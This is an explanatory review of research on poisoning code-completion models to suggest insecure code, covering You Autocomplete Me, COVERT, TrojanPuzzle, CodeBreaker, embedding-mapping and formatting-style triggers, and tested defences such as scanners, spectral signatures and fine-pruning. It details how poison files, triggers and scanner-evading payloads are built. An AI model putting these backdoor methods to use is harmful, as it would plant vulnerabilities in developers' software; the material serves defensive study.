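# Poisoning code-completion models to suggest insecure code: from You Autocomplete Me to CodeBreaker

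## How can training data make a code-completion model suggest insecure code?

A code-completion model is a language model that suggests the next piece of code based on what a programmer has already written. Companies and researchers train these models on large collections of public code, mostly from GitHub, a site where anyone can publish a project. An attacker can exploit this through data poisoning, which means planting crafted examples in data that others will use to train a model. The trained model then suggests insecure code in situations the attacker chose. A programmer who accepts the suggestion adds the vulnerability to their own program, which the attacker never has to access or even know about.

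In *You Autocomplete Me* (2021), Schuster, Song and colleagues developed the attack and measured it on two completion models. Two later attacks, TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker (both 2024), use the same idea but are designed to hide the planted code. *Hidden in the Comments* (2026), a study of malicious text that code models read while they work, classifies all three as training-time attacks, separate from attacks that enter through the developer's prompt or other text in the model's context.

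### How planted examples change the ranking

A language model works on tokens, which are short units of text or code. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens so far, and a completion tool shows the most likely candidates, usually five. During training, the model predicts each token in the training files from the tokens before it. If it gave the actual next token a probability p, its error on that token is −log p, which is close to zero when p is near 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this error across all the files, which moves the probabilities toward the frequencies in the data. If programmers nearly always follow a certain line with option A, the tool therefore lists A first.

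This procedure doesn't distinguish good code from common code. An attacker who adds enough files in which option B follows that same line can make B the model's top suggestion. The number needed depends on how often the line occurs in legitimate code, and security choices are rare. Schuster and colleagues found code that selects a mode for AES, the standard encryption cipher, in only 2% of the 2,800 repositories (published projects) in their training data, or about 56. A few hundred planted files can probably outweigh the legitimate examples of such a choice, yet they are such a small part of the whole collection that the model's other suggestions hardly change.

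Many completion tools also use static analysis, which examines code without running it. The tool infers a variable's type, removes candidates that would be invalid code at that point, and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. Insecure code is usually valid, so this filter lets it through. Research on poisoning mostly uses "static analysis" to mean checking code for known weaknesses with tools such as Semgrep or CodeQL.

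### Who can plant the examples, and where the trigger comes from

Model poisoning is the more direct route. The attacker alters the trained model itself, for instance by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. The attacker needs access to the model, and might get it by controlling the editor plugin that hosts the model or the server on which a company trains it, or by supplying the model from outside. Schuster and colleagues point out that software companies review every line of production code and can trace it to a person, but typically keep no such history for the files that hold a model's parameters.

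Data poisoning requires much less access than modifying the model's parameters. Any owner of one of the thousands of repositories in a training collection can add files to it, and an attacker whose project is too obscure for inclusion can try to inflate its popularity. But the attacker has less control over the result, because the developer trains the model as usual and the model also learns from the rest of the data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, also distinguishes control over part of the training data from the ability to modify a model's parameters in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It lists code models that suggest insecure code among the possible outcomes of data poisoning.

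Either route can leave a backdoor in the model, a planted behavior that appears only when a trigger is present. In the best-known early example, which NIST dates to 2017, researchers added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then gave the attacker's label to any picture with the patch. This works because the attacker can add the patch to a picture before submitting it. Similarly, a malware author who wants a poisoned detector to pass a malicious file can add the trigger to that file.

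An attacker who poisons a code-completion model can neither see nor edit the model's input, which is the code in the victim's editor. The trigger therefore has to be something that victims write on their own, such as a call to an encryption library up to the point where the programmer must name a mode. The payload is the insecure code that the attacker wants the model to suggest, which *You Autocomplete Me* calls the "bait". It has to look plausible at that point, or the programmer will pass over it. These conditions rule out most triggers an attacker might invent, but they also give the attack a wide reach, because in this example every programmer who has to choose a mode sets off the trigger.

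### The three payloads

AES encrypts data in blocks, and the programmer has to choose a mode, a rule for handling data longer than one block. ECB, the first payload, encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks of data produce identical blocks of encrypted text, and an eavesdropper can see patterns in the data without the key. CBC, the mode GPT-2 favored before the attacks, mixes each block with the previous encrypted block. Programmers still use ECB, though a draft revision of NIST's *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (2024) proposed retiring it as a way to keep data confidential.

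The SSLv3 payload selects an old protocol for protecting network connections, whose flaws let someone between the two parties steal web credentials. It made a good payload because the setting that selects it, PROTOCOL_SSLv3, looks almost the same as PROTOCOL_SSLv23, the most common setting in Python code at the time. Despite its name, PROTOCOL_SSLv23 excludes both SSLv2 and SSLv3 and accepts only their successor, TLS. The payload is less useful now because the OpenSSL project, which maintains a widely used encryption library, had long disabled SSLv3 by default and removed it in version 4.0 (OpenSSL, 2026), so a program that relies on that version cannot open an SSLv3 connection.

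The remaining payload is a low iteration count for password-based encryption, in which a program turns a password into a key by running a hash function repeatedly. An attacker must repeat all those runs for each password guess, so a low count makes guessing faster. Schuster and colleagues took 1,000 iterations as the recommended minimum. A lower number is easy to overlook in the middle of a function call.

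### What goes into the poison files

Schuster and colleagues took the 3,400 most popular Python repositories, after filtering, from a 2020 archive of GitHub. They set aside 600 for validation and testing and trained two models on the other 2,800. One used GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with over 100 million parameters, which processes code as plain text, including comments. The other was their own version of Pythia, a Microsoft system built on an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes a sequence step by step. Pythia uses the syntactic structure of the code, ignores comments and predicts only attributes, the names that follow a dot. It cannot suggest a number of iterations, so that payload applied only to GPT-2.

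Each attack relied mainly on a set of insecure examples, usually 800. These were ordinary files from the collection with one added line that contained the security choice and completed it with the payload. The files had to be syntactically valid but did not have to work, since nobody runs training data.

A model trained on hundreds of files in which ECB follows a mention of the encryption module may start to suggest ECB wherever the module appears, even where it makes no sense. For ECB and SSLv3, the researchers therefore usually added another 800 files that use other attributes of the same module correctly, to preserve the model's accuracy around the payload.

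A targeted attack, meant to affect only a single project, company or developer, also needs secure counterexamples. (NIST uses "targeted poisoning" more broadly, for any attack that changes a model's output on a small number of chosen inputs.) The attacker looks for text that recurs near the top of the target's files and hardly anywhere else, such as a copyright notice, an author's name or an import of the project's own module. The text must be near the top because these models read only the code before the cursor. The insecure examples contain this text, while the counterexamples omit it and make the same security choice safely. The model learns from these examples to suggest the insecure option when the identifying text is present and the secure option otherwise.

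Many projects have such identifying text. In vj4, a platform for programming contests, two module names covered 77% of the files. In Sugar Tensor, a machine-learning library, a single line with the author's address covered 92%. None of 1,000 files sampled at random from other projects contained any of these features. But across more than 200 repositories, three features covered over half of the files in only 60% of them, or 50% if comments were excluded. For the attack experiments, Schuster and colleagues picked targets where at most three features covered at least 75% of the files, so their figures for targeted attacks describe projects that are easy to single out.

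### A worked case: basicRAT

One of the targets was basicRAT, a small research program for controlling a computer remotely, which encrypts its traffic with AES. The search for identifying text found that its files begin with a standard line declaring the character encoding, followed by a gap and an empty comment. The encoding line alone appears in about 10% of the training files, but the whole pattern appears in only 0.1%. The trigger, code that selects an AES mode, appears in 2% of repositories. Multiplying 0.1% by 2%, the researchers estimated that the pattern and the trigger would coincide by accident in about two files per 100,000 repositories.

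They then poisoned the GPT-2 model directly by fine-tuning it. Before the attack, at the line where basicRAT sets its encryption mode, the model gave CBC 91.7% and ECB 3.8%. After the attack, it gave ECB 100.0%, to one decimal place. These percentages are shares among the attributes of the AES module, because the researchers simulated a tool that filters out all other suggestions. The first choice in a file matters most because the model tends to repeat what the programmer picked earlier.

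The counterexamples made the model slightly safer outside the target. In four files from other projects that also choose an encryption mode, its average confidence in ECB fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. Four files is a very small sample, but the larger experiments on GPT-2 showed the same pattern. A reviewer of the paper noticed that basicRAT already misused cryptography in another way before the attack, so poisoning adds to mistakes that programmers make on their own.

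### Results across models and payloads

For their main measurements, Schuster and colleagues inserted security choices into real test files (1,500 for the untargeted attacks) and counted how often the payload was the model's top suggestion. Their 2020 preprint reports lower figures for some of the same attacks (75% for ECB under untargeted model poisoning, compared with 100% in the final paper), so figures from the two versions are not interchangeable.

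Untargeted data poisoning worked very well on GPT-2. ECB went from being the top suggestion in 0% of cases to 100%, SSLv3 from 2.2% to 90.5%, and the low iteration count from 0.6% to 77.4%. All three results came from a single training run on data that contained the poison files for every payload. General accuracy did not suffer. The attribute that the original programmer chose was among the clean GPT-2 model's top five suggestions 92.7% of the time, compared with 92.6% to 92.9% for the data-poisoned models, so a developer who monitors this figure would see nothing wrong. Accuracy did fall for attributes closer to the payload. Across the data-poisoning experiments, top-suggestion accuracy for other attributes of the SSL module fell from 41% to 29% on average, and for the AES module from 60% to 50%.

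The paper also reports that its attacks almost always bring the payload into the top five suggestions. For GPT-2 this means little, because the top five already included ECB in 100% of cases and SSLv3 in 91.2% before any attack, so the main finding is the change in the first suggestion.

Pythia almost entirely resisted the ECB payload. After data poisoning, targeted or untargeted, it never ranked ECB first, and its average confidence in ECB stayed below 1%. Even untargeted model poisoning made ECB the top suggestion in only 0.1% of cases. Schuster and colleagues note that Pythia is less susceptible to this payload but don't explain why. Untargeted data poisoning was more effective with SSLv3, which became Pythia's top suggestion in 39.5% of cases, up from zero.

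Data poisoning falls furthest behind in targeted attacks. The table shows the share of files in which the payload was the top suggestion after such an attack.

| Model and payload | Model poisoning: target's files | Model poisoning: other files | Data poisoning: target's files | Data poisoning: other files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 73.6% | 0.3% | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 69.6% | 0.8% | 46.3% | 25.0% |
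| GPT-2, low iteration count | 71.5% | 0.1% | 37.7% | 25.4% |
| Pythia, ECB | 27.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 58.2% | 3.3% | 96.7% | 11.7% |

With model poisoning, GPT-2 suggested ECB first in nearly three quarters of the target's files and almost nowhere else. With data poisoning, it suggested ECB first in about half of the target's files and more than a fifth of everyone else's, even though the researchers had increased the poisoning data for GPT-2 to 3,000 insecure examples and 3,000 counterexamples and repeated the identifying text within each insecure file. These suggestions outside the target put other developers at risk, and they make it harder for an attacker to harm one company quietly, because one of those developers might report the problem.

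The exception is Pythia with SSLv3, where data poisoning even beat model poisoning on the target's files. This result is weak evidence because the data-poisoning experiments covered only three repositories per payload.

All of these figures count suggestions. No programmers took part, so there is no data on how often someone would accept ECB from the top of a list, and the researchers' expectation that inexperienced developers would do so is untested. The abstract mentions "a few specially-crafted files", but the experiments used between 800 and 6,000 for each attack. Every insecure example contained its payload as ordinary, readable code, so a defender who suspected ECB could easily find it by searching the training data.

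## Can the poison be hidden from tools that scan for insecure code?

Static analysis can easily catch the readable payloads of the 2021 attack. *TROJANPUZZLE* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) recreated that attack with a payload that Semgrep already had a rule for, and the rule found every poison file. A company that scanned its training data and dropped the flagged files would have stopped that attack before training began.

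### Moving the payload into documentation

Python programmers often document their code in docstrings, which are blocks of text in the file that do nothing when the program runs. Scanners generally skip docstrings, even though language models train on them.

COVERT, the simpler of the two attacks that Aghakhani and colleagues propose, puts the entire poison file inside a docstring. Because the docstring contains the surrounding code as well as the payload, the model learns to suggest the payload after that kind of code, and it does the same in real code. If the docstring contained only the payload, the model would learn to suggest it only inside documentation. The same method should work in any language that allows multi-line comments.

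COVERT still spells out the whole payload, however, so a plain text search that includes docstrings can find it.

### Leaving a word out

TrojanPuzzle removes part of the payload from the training data and teaches the model to put it back. For example, suppose someone wants a model to write "serve with mustard", but a filter deletes any recipe that contains those words. They write a recipe that opens with "Today's shopping: velvet" and ends with "serve with velvet", then make many copies that replace "velvet" in both places with another word, such as "harbor" or "Tuesday". The model can learn from these recipes that the last word repeats the word after "shopping". When a cook later types "Today's shopping: mustard", the model finishes with "serve with mustard", a phrase that was not in its training data.

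In the real attack, the missing word is a suspicious part of the payload. Each poison file replaces it with a random word that also appears in a line near the top of the file. Transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, are good at this kind of copying because their attention mechanism lets them look back at earlier words when choosing the next one.

The attack depends on victims writing the missing word themselves, on the right line. For web pages built with Flask, a Python web framework, they almost certainly will, because 98% of the relevant files in the researchers' collection had an import line containing the word. For database queries, the missing part was a pair of quotation marks, and only 37% of the relevant files had them.

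### How often the hidden payload came out

Aghakhani and colleagues tested both attacks on CodeGen, a family of open code models from Salesforce, in sizes of 350 million and 2.7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 80,000 Python files, of which 160 (0.2%) were poison. Those 160 came from just ten original files, copied 16 times each. The payloads covered four weaknesses:

- cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run scripts in other visitors' browsers;
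- path traversal, which lets a user reach files outside the intended folder;
- unsafe deserialization, where loading a data file can run commands hidden in it;
- SQL injection, where user input changes a database query.

For each weakness, they set aside 40 files, cut each one off just before the secure choice, and had the model continue from there. They measured attack@k, the share of these prompts for which at least one of the first k suggestions contains the payload. This favors the attacker, since at k = 10 one insecure suggestion out of ten counts as a success. They repeated every test at three temperatures (a setting that controls how random the suggestions are) and reported the best result.

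| Attack | 350M model, attack@10 | 350M model, attack@50 | 2.7B model, attack@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attack (payload in ordinary code) | 41.88% | 56.88% | 35.42% |
| COVERT | 41.25% | 54.58% | 34.58% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 20.42% | 38.54% | 18.54% |

These are averages over the four weaknesses and over one, two and three epochs, or passes through the training data. Moving the payload into docstrings barely lowered the attack's success rate. Leaving a word out cut the success rate at k = 10 by about half.

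Some of these suggestions would have appeared without any poison. Before fine-tuning, the smaller model produced the path-traversal payload for 12.5% of the prompts and the SQL payload for 2.5%, counting ten suggestions per prompt. It never produced the other two payloads. The average across all four is just under 4%, so TrojanPuzzle's 20% is still a clear effect.

Cross-site scripting was the hardest payload to plant. Aghakhani and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of the insecure call, which occurred only seven times in the 18,310 repositories they collected, compared with 504 times for the path-traversal payload. To their surprise, more training weakened the attacks. In the path-traversal test, TrojanPuzzle's attack@10 fell from 52.5% after two epochs to 17.5% after ten, and the plain attack's fell from 72.5% to 45%.

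They also tried a targeted attack, in which every poison file included the author's address that identified Sugar Tensor in the 2021 experiments. After three epochs, attack@50 was 75% for the plain attack, 70% for COVERT and 45% for TrojanPuzzle. But every test prompt contained the address, so we can't tell from these rates whether the model would also suggest insecure code to other developers.

### CodeBreaker: disguising the payload itself

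COVERT and TrojanPuzzle hide the payload only until the model suggests it. The suggestion is ordinary insecure code, which a scanner can flag in the victim's editor. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2024) designed CodeBreaker, the attack in *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models*, to address this weakness. They add that a company can defeat both earlier attacks by stripping comments and docstrings from its training data.

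CodeBreaker keeps the payload in normal code but rewrites it so that scanners miss the flaw. The researchers asked GPT-4 to rewrite an insecure snippet while keeping its flaw, ran scanners on the results, and sent the most promising versions back for another round until the scanners stopped flagging them. The victim's model learns the rewritten form, so its suggestions take that form too. The researchers rewrote a second version further to get past GPT-4 acting as a code reviewer, and aimed a third at ChatGPT.

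Rewriting the payloads to avoid detection makes them look less like code a programmer would write. Yan and colleagues scored similarity by comparing the code's structure before and after rewriting, with 1 meaning no change. Across 15 weaknesses, payloads rewritten to evade scanners averaged between 0.60 and 0.92, while those rewritten to evade GPT-4 scored between 0.24 and 0.75.

The attack tests again used the 350-million-parameter CodeGen model and 160 poison files among 80,000, but 20 of the 160 were now unaltered secure files. The researchers generated ten suggestions for each of 40 prompts, once with the trigger in the prompt and once without, for 400 suggestions each time. In the cross-site scripting case, with a comment as the trigger, the attack designed to evade static analysis produced 178 suggestions containing the payload after one epoch. The plain attack produced 154, all of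 them detectable.

The plain attack then moved ahead, by 162 to 138 after two epochs and by 154 to 123 after three. CodeBreaker therefore helps the payload get past the scanner but doesn't make the model suggest it more often. The disguise rarely broke the code. When the researchers checked the suggestions by hand, 97.2% of the payloads from this version worked as intended.

COVERT did much worse here than in the earlier paper, producing only 25 insecure suggestions, and TrojanPuzzle produced 14. In another case, where the payload turns off the check of a website's security certificate, COVERT again came close to the plain attack, with 175 insecure suggestions to the plain attack's 199. COVERT nearly matched the plain attack in the averages reported by Aghakhani and colleagues, but it evidently doesn't do so for every payload and trigger.

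### False alarms

Yan and colleagues also counted false alarms, which are suggestions that contained the payload even though the trigger was absent. They tried three triggers: a comment, an unrelated import line, and the import line that the library's users normally write. The table gives the number of insecure suggestions out of 400 after one epoch, for the version built to evade static analysis.

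| Weakness | Trigger | With trigger | Without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | Comment | 178 | 2 |
| Cross-site scripting | Unrelated import | 173 | 73 |
| Cross-site scripting | Usual import | 157 | 32 |
| Certificate check off | Comment | 178 | 1 |
| Certificate check off | Unrelated import | 107 | 4 |
| Certificate check off | Usual import | 22 | 3 |
| Server open to all networks | Comment | 176 | 129 |
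| Server open to all networks | Unrelated import | 228 | 123 |
| Server open to all networks | Usual import | 232 | 203 |

For cross-site scripting, false alarms were rare with the comment and frequent with the two code triggers. Yan and colleagues suggest that an import line looks too much like ordinary code for the model to treat it as a signal. The other two weaknesses didn't follow this pattern. Hardly any trigger caused false alarms with the certificate payload, while all of them did with the network payload, including the comment. More training reduced false alarms, which fell from 73 to 15 by the third epoch for the unrelated import.

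The rows for the usual import warrant some caution. Most files that use a library already import it, so many of the prompts "without" the trigger probably contained it.

### Was the comparison fair?

In these tests, the researchers themselves inserted the trigger into the prompts. The figure of 178 suggestions out of 400 therefore applies when a developer happens to write the attacker's comment, a full English sentence.

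Yan and colleagues took this setup from the early version of TrojanPuzzle, which also needed an explicit trigger. Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025) object in *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* that an attacker who relies on such a trigger needs a way to write into the victim's prompt. Aghakhani and colleagues removed the explicit trigger in their revised version of January 2024, the source of the TrojanPuzzle figures above. In that version, the coding situation itself is the trigger, and the missing word comes from an import line that most victims have already written. Yan and colleagues complain that TrojanPuzzle is hard to set off because the victim must supply a particular word. That is fair to the early version but much less fair to the revised one, except for payloads like the SQL example.

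Yan and colleagues then repeated the cross-site scripting test under the revised conditions. Without an inserted trigger, the three versions of CodeBreaker reached an average attack@50 of 39.17%, 38.33% and 40.83%. The older attacks also produced insecure suggestions fairly often, but the researchers scored those attacks as zero because scanners or GPT-4 could detect every one.

That zero applies only if the developer scans each suggestion and acts on the warning. For anyone who doesn't, the plain attack is just as dangerous as a disguised one. Aghakhani and colleagues leave such scanning out of their analysis because a payload need not be a vulnerability. For example, a cloud company could poison a model to recommend its own libraries over a rival's, and a security scanner wouldn't flag those suggestions.

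### From copying a word to translating it

TrojanPuzzle fails if no line in the victim's files contains a word from the payload. Rubel and colleagues looked at seven weaknesses and found no suitable line for four of them. To get around this, they generalize TrojanPuzzle to a mapping M that turns a word from the victim's file into the missing word of the payload. TrojanPuzzle copies the word unchanged, so M(t) = t. Other mappings can work too, if the model can learn them from examples. A model that has seen France paired with Paris and Japan with Tokyo can complete Italy with Rome, even if no example mentions Rome.

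The rule M replaces one token with another using embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens in a language model. The attacker picks a token o from a line that the victims' files share and computes the difference d = φ(b) − φ(o), where b is the missing payload token and φ(t) is the embedding of token t. M(t) is the token whose embedding is closest to φ(t) + d. The poison files contain many other pairs linked by the same difference but never the pair o and b, so the model has to infer b when o appears in a victim's file. Because the altered payload no longer matches a scanner's rule, the attacker can put it in ordinary code, where stripping comments doesn't remove it.

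This lets the attacker use nearly any line as the trigger. Rubel and colleagues chose a license notice found in 0.13% of their training files and tested CodeGen models with 350 million, 2 billion and 6 billion parameters. For path traversal, 64%, 77% and 73% of suggestions carried the payload when the notice was present, and 6% or 7% did when it was absent. ECB, the weak encryption mode from the 2021 paper, appeared in 57% and 69% of suggestions from the two smaller models, but on the largest the notice made no real difference (13% with it, 12% without). The rate for unsafe deserialization fell from 41% on the smallest model to 12% on the largest. The cross-site scripting payload and the low iteration count hardly ever appeared.

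These results also required poisoning 2% of the training data, ten times the share in the TrojanPuzzle experiments. Rubel and colleagues tried 0.2% with the copying rule on the smallest model. For path traversal, the trigger then had no effect, with 12% insecure suggestions without it and 13% with it. For the low iteration count, the trigger raised the rate from 1% to 32%. The amount of poison needed therefore depends heavily on the payload, and nobody has yet measured the minimum for the new mapping.

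Rubel and colleagues' most ambitious idea was to let the attacker choose the payload after training. Numbers in an innocent-looking comment would determine which words of the prompt the model combined. This requires someone who can edit the victim's files, and even with 10% poison it worked well only when the model had to choose among three to five tokens. With 10 to 15 tokens, fewer than one suggestion in ten was right. The researchers see no practical use for it on models of this size.

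### Coding style as the trigger

All the triggers so far are pieces of text or particular coding tasks. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) uses the code's layout instead. Many programmers run a formatter, which automatically sets indentation and line breaks in a recognizable style. Of the 100 most popular Python repositories, after exclusions, 68% require contributors to follow such a style. The attacker picks one formatter's style as the trigger, and developers who use that formatter produce it in every file without typing any special word.

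In this model-poisoning attack, the attacker fine-tunes an open model and publishes it as a secure coding assistant. Off-the-shelf models are not very sensitive to formatting, so Tran and colleagues first trained theirs on about 100,000 real files to recognize five common formatting styles. The trigger was the style of the formatter Yapf, the most distinctive of the five. They then trained the model on 13,638 to 32,706 examples per weakness, half of them insecure code in the Yapf style and half secure code without it.

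The table shows the percentage of completions that were vulnerable, first with Yapf formatting and then without. "Real code" means files from public repositories that perform a relevant task. "Generated code" means test files that a language model wrote in the same way as the training examples.

| Weakness | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, real code | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, generated code | Llama 3.3 70B, generated code | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 14B, generated code |
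|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improper input validation | 90.9 / 5.8 | 94.9 / 3.2 | 95.4 / 4.0 | 82.5 / 9.1 |
| Path traversal | 64.8 / 5.4 | 87.6 / 12.8 | 89.8 / 13.1 | 75.8 / 9.5 |
| Command injection | 80.9 / 3.6 | 93.0 / 24.4 | 89.7 / 22.6 | 68.9 / 33.7 |
| Cross-site scripting | 95.2 / 9.5 | 94.1 / 17.7 | 93.1 / 14.3 | 67.8 / 13.6 |
| SQL injection | 35.3 / 1.1 | 67.2 / 25.3 | 71.7 / 18.0 | 27.5 / 13.8 |

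These rates are much higher than those of the data-poisoning attacks, and on much larger models. They are based on a single suggestion per prompt. The real-code column is more informative, since the generated test files closely resemble the training examples. Some of the vulnerable code in the no-trigger figures isn't due to the poison, because the original Qwen model already wrote vulnerable code for up to 29.3% of the generated prompts. The comparison prompts had no formatting at all, so the table can't show how the model would respond to code from a different formatter.

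The poisoned models also became worse at programming. According to the abstract, they lost under 5% on two standard tests, HumanEval and MBPP, but the paper's results for the Qwen model are worse. Its score fell by 2.5 to 11.6 points on HumanEval, depending on the weakness planted, and by 6.1 to 9.8 points on MBPP. A buyer who compared the model with the original might notice the drop.

Tran and colleagues didn't disguise the payload. They counted a completion as vulnerable only if CodeQL flagged it, so at least one common scanner can detect every success in the table. But the developer can't scan the training examples, because they download a finished model without its training files.

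## Which defenses have been tested, and how well do they work?

A company that trains its own completion model can filter the training files, repair the trained model, check its suggestions, or trace a bad suggestion to the files that caused it. A developer who downloads a finished model can only repair it or check its suggestions. Researchers have tried all four approaches on code completion, mostly with small models and a few payloads.

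### Filtering the training files

Static analysis can remove poison if the scanner has a rule for the payload and the payload appears in ordinary code. Rubel and colleagues ran Semgrep, partly with rules they wrote, on 2,800 poison files for each of seven payloads. When the payload was undisguised, Semgrep flagged more than 80% of the files for six payloads. It flagged only 40% for path traversal, because the rule ignores calls that don't handle user input. After the researchers replaced a word of the payload, as their attack requires, Semgrep flagged only copies of files that it would have flagged before the attack.

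A scanner can also miss an undisguised payload. When Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested CodeQL on poison files for cross-site scripting in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, it missed 53% of the undisguised files and all the COVERT and TrojanPuzzle files. Semgrep's dedicated rule had caught every undisguised cross-site scripting file in tests by Aghakhani and colleagues, so a company's protection depends heavily on which rules it runs. A detector based on a language model missed between 62% and 89% of the poison, depending on the attack.

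A company could instead look for near-duplicates, since the 160 TrojanPuzzle files were copies of ten originals with a few words changed. To test whether the attacks work without these copies, Rubel and colleagues inserted the relevant functions into a different file each time. On their smallest model, the share of suggestions with the ECB payload stayed at 57%, and path traversal with the copying rule fell only from 66% to 64%. Unsafe deserialization dropped from 41% to 22%. Removing near-duplicates would therefore weaken some attacks, but an attacker can avoid detection by preparing more varied files.

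Unusually large repositories are another possible warning sign. The 800 insecure files of the 2021 attack would stand out in a single repository, because only 1.5% of repositories have more or bigger files. But Schuster and colleagues found that dropping all repositories of at least that size would remove about 42% of the code in their collection. The attacker could also spread the files over several projects.

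Targeted attacks give the defender something to search for, because the poison files must contain text that identifies the target. A company could search the training collection for other people's projects that contain its copyright notice or module names. Schuster and colleagues expect this to work, although each company would have to run its own search. A general code-similarity checker did not help. On average, it matched 42 lines between a target's files and the poison files, and 46 lines between the target's files and randomly chosen ones.

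### Looking for unnatural code

Some filters use a language model to find code that looks odd. They usually measure perplexity, the exponential of the model's average error per token. With the error −log p used in training, a file of n tokens has perplexity exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ). Poison files containing random words should have high perplexity.

A few odd words hardly change the average perplexity of a file with hundreds or thousands of tokens. When Rubel and colleagues discarded the 2% of files with the highest perplexity under a clean model, they removed at most 3.2% of the poison. To catch 80% of it, they would have had to discard at least 48% of the training data.

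KillBadCode, the method in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning* (2025), tests individual tokens instead. The defender trains a small model on a few clean code snippets, which need no labels, and uses it to measure how each token affects the naturalness of a set of snippets. Tokens that make code less natural are likely triggers. The method beat four others across 20 detection scenarios.

This approach suits attacks that insert a strange name or phrase. It would probably be less effective against completion attacks whose trigger is an ordinary import line. TrojanPuzzle inserts strange words, but a different one in each poisoned copy, so no single token identifies them all.

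Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, tested triggers that are rare but equivalent ways of writing the same code, such as a "while" loop where most programmers would use "for". These triggers contain no strange text. The tests covered tasks other than code completion, such as finding defects and translating between programming languages. Existing defenses detected the new triggers about 25% less often than inserted names or dead code. Having a language model rewrite the code in a standard style disrupted 63% of the new triggers on average, compared with more than 97% of the older kinds.

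### Looking for poison inside the model

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both require the defender to train a model on the suspect data. The defender then runs each training file through the model and records the file's internal representation, a long list of numbers that the model computes before predicting the next token. If the model processes poisoned files differently from clean ones, their lists may differ too.

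Activation clustering reduces each file's list of activations to a few numbers (ten in the 2021 test) and sorts the files into two groups by similarity. The defender treats one group as poison and discards it.

The spectral-signature method scores each file by how far its representation lies from the average along the direction in which the representations vary most. The score is |(rᵢ − r̄) · v|, where rᵢ is the representation of file i, r̄ is the average over all files, and v is that direction. The defender discards files that score above a threshold. The method works if the poison causes much of the variation along v.

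Schuster and colleagues tested activation clustering and spectral signatures under conditions that favored the defender, who could use the attacker's own samples as a guide. Activation clustering still wrongly flagged between 33.6% and 87.5% of the clean files, and spectral signatures between 17.8% and 89.8%. For the untargeted ECB attack on GPT-2, activation clustering flagged 86% of the poisoned files and 81% of the clean ones, which is hardly better than discarding files at random. The best result was for the targeted SSLv3 attack on Pythia, where spectral signatures flagged all the poisoned files but also 17.8% of the clean ones.

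Spectral signatures worked much better for Rubel and colleagues. Discarding 2% of the training data removed 56% to 66% of the poison from the copying and mapping attacks, and most of the discarded data was poison. Discarding about 3% removed 80%. Their poison made up 2% of the training data and was mostly near-copies, which probably made it easier to find. The defender also has to guess the amount of poison to set the threshold.

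Removing 80% of the poison may not be enough, either. The remaining fifth would still be about 0.4% of the training data, and the copying attack had worked for the low iteration count with half that amount.

Gao and colleagues had only 20 poison files out of 80,000 for most attacks. They tried two clustering methods on the model's representations, and each missed more than half of the poison files in every test.

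### Repairing a poisoned model

Fine-pruning assumes that a backdoor relies partly on units that are mostly inactive on normal input. The defender runs clean code through the model, removes the least active units, and fine-tunes the rest on clean code to restore accuracy. The defender needs clean data that represents everything the model is supposed to do, but doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload.

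The table compares three tests on completion models. The figures from the 2021 paper show how often the payload was the top suggestion after untargeted data poisoning. The other figures are attack@10 with 4% of the units pruned.

| Tested by | Attack and payload | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schuster and colleagues | GPT-2, ECB | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| Schuster and colleagues | GPT-2, SSLv3 | 90.5% | 0.1% |
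| Schuster and colleagues | Pythia, SSLv3 | 39.5% | 7.3% |
| Aghakhani and colleagues | Plain attack, path traversal | 80% | 55% |
| Aghakhani and colleagues | TrojanPuzzle, path traversal | 55% | 25% |
| Rubel and colleagues | Copying rule, path traversal | 84% | 29% |
| Rubel and colleagues | Copying rule, low iteration count | 91% | 48% |
| Rubel and colleagues | Mapping rule, ECB | 79% | 25% |

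In the 2021 test, fine-pruning almost completely removed the payload from the top of GPT-2's list of suggestions. Schuster and colleagues reported that it lowered accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Pythia, although their detailed results imply slightly larger drops (2.5 and 7.1). They considered this a serious loss for a completion tool. For GPT-2, the loss was about three times the average drop that model poisoning had caused.

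Aghakhani and colleagues concluded that fine-pruning did not fully stop their attacks, while Rubel and colleagues called it a viable defense. Yet their path-traversal results are close, at 25% for TrojanPuzzle and 29% for the equivalent copying attack. The verdicts differ partly because Rubel and colleagues also tested prompts without the trigger, and 23% of those produced the payload too. The trigger had lost most of its effect, and the model would have suggested much of the remaining insecure code anyway. The low-iteration-count attack did survive fine-pruning, since only 2% of prompts without the trigger produced its payload.

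The amount of clean data also differed. Aghakhani and colleagues fine-tuned the pruned model on 10,000 files for ten epochs, and its score on the HumanEval programming test fell slightly. Rubel and colleagues used 3 GB of clean code and saw no loss of quality, but they admit that obtaining that much trustworthy code is about as hard as building the original training set.

Part of the benefit may come from more training. In the path-traversal tests, ten epochs of training on the poisoned data, without any pruning, brought the rates for TrojanPuzzle and the plain attack below those in the table. The comparison is rough because those epochs covered eight times as many files.

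Fine-pruning also needs clean data that is free of poison. When Aghakhani and colleagues put ten poison files among the 10,000 files used for fine-pruning, TrojanPuzzle's success rate was unchanged at 55% after three epochs, compared with 37.5% when the data was clean. After ten epochs, TrojanPuzzle's rate was 25% in both cases, but the plain attack still succeeded 65% of the time with the poison files, compared with 55% on clean data.

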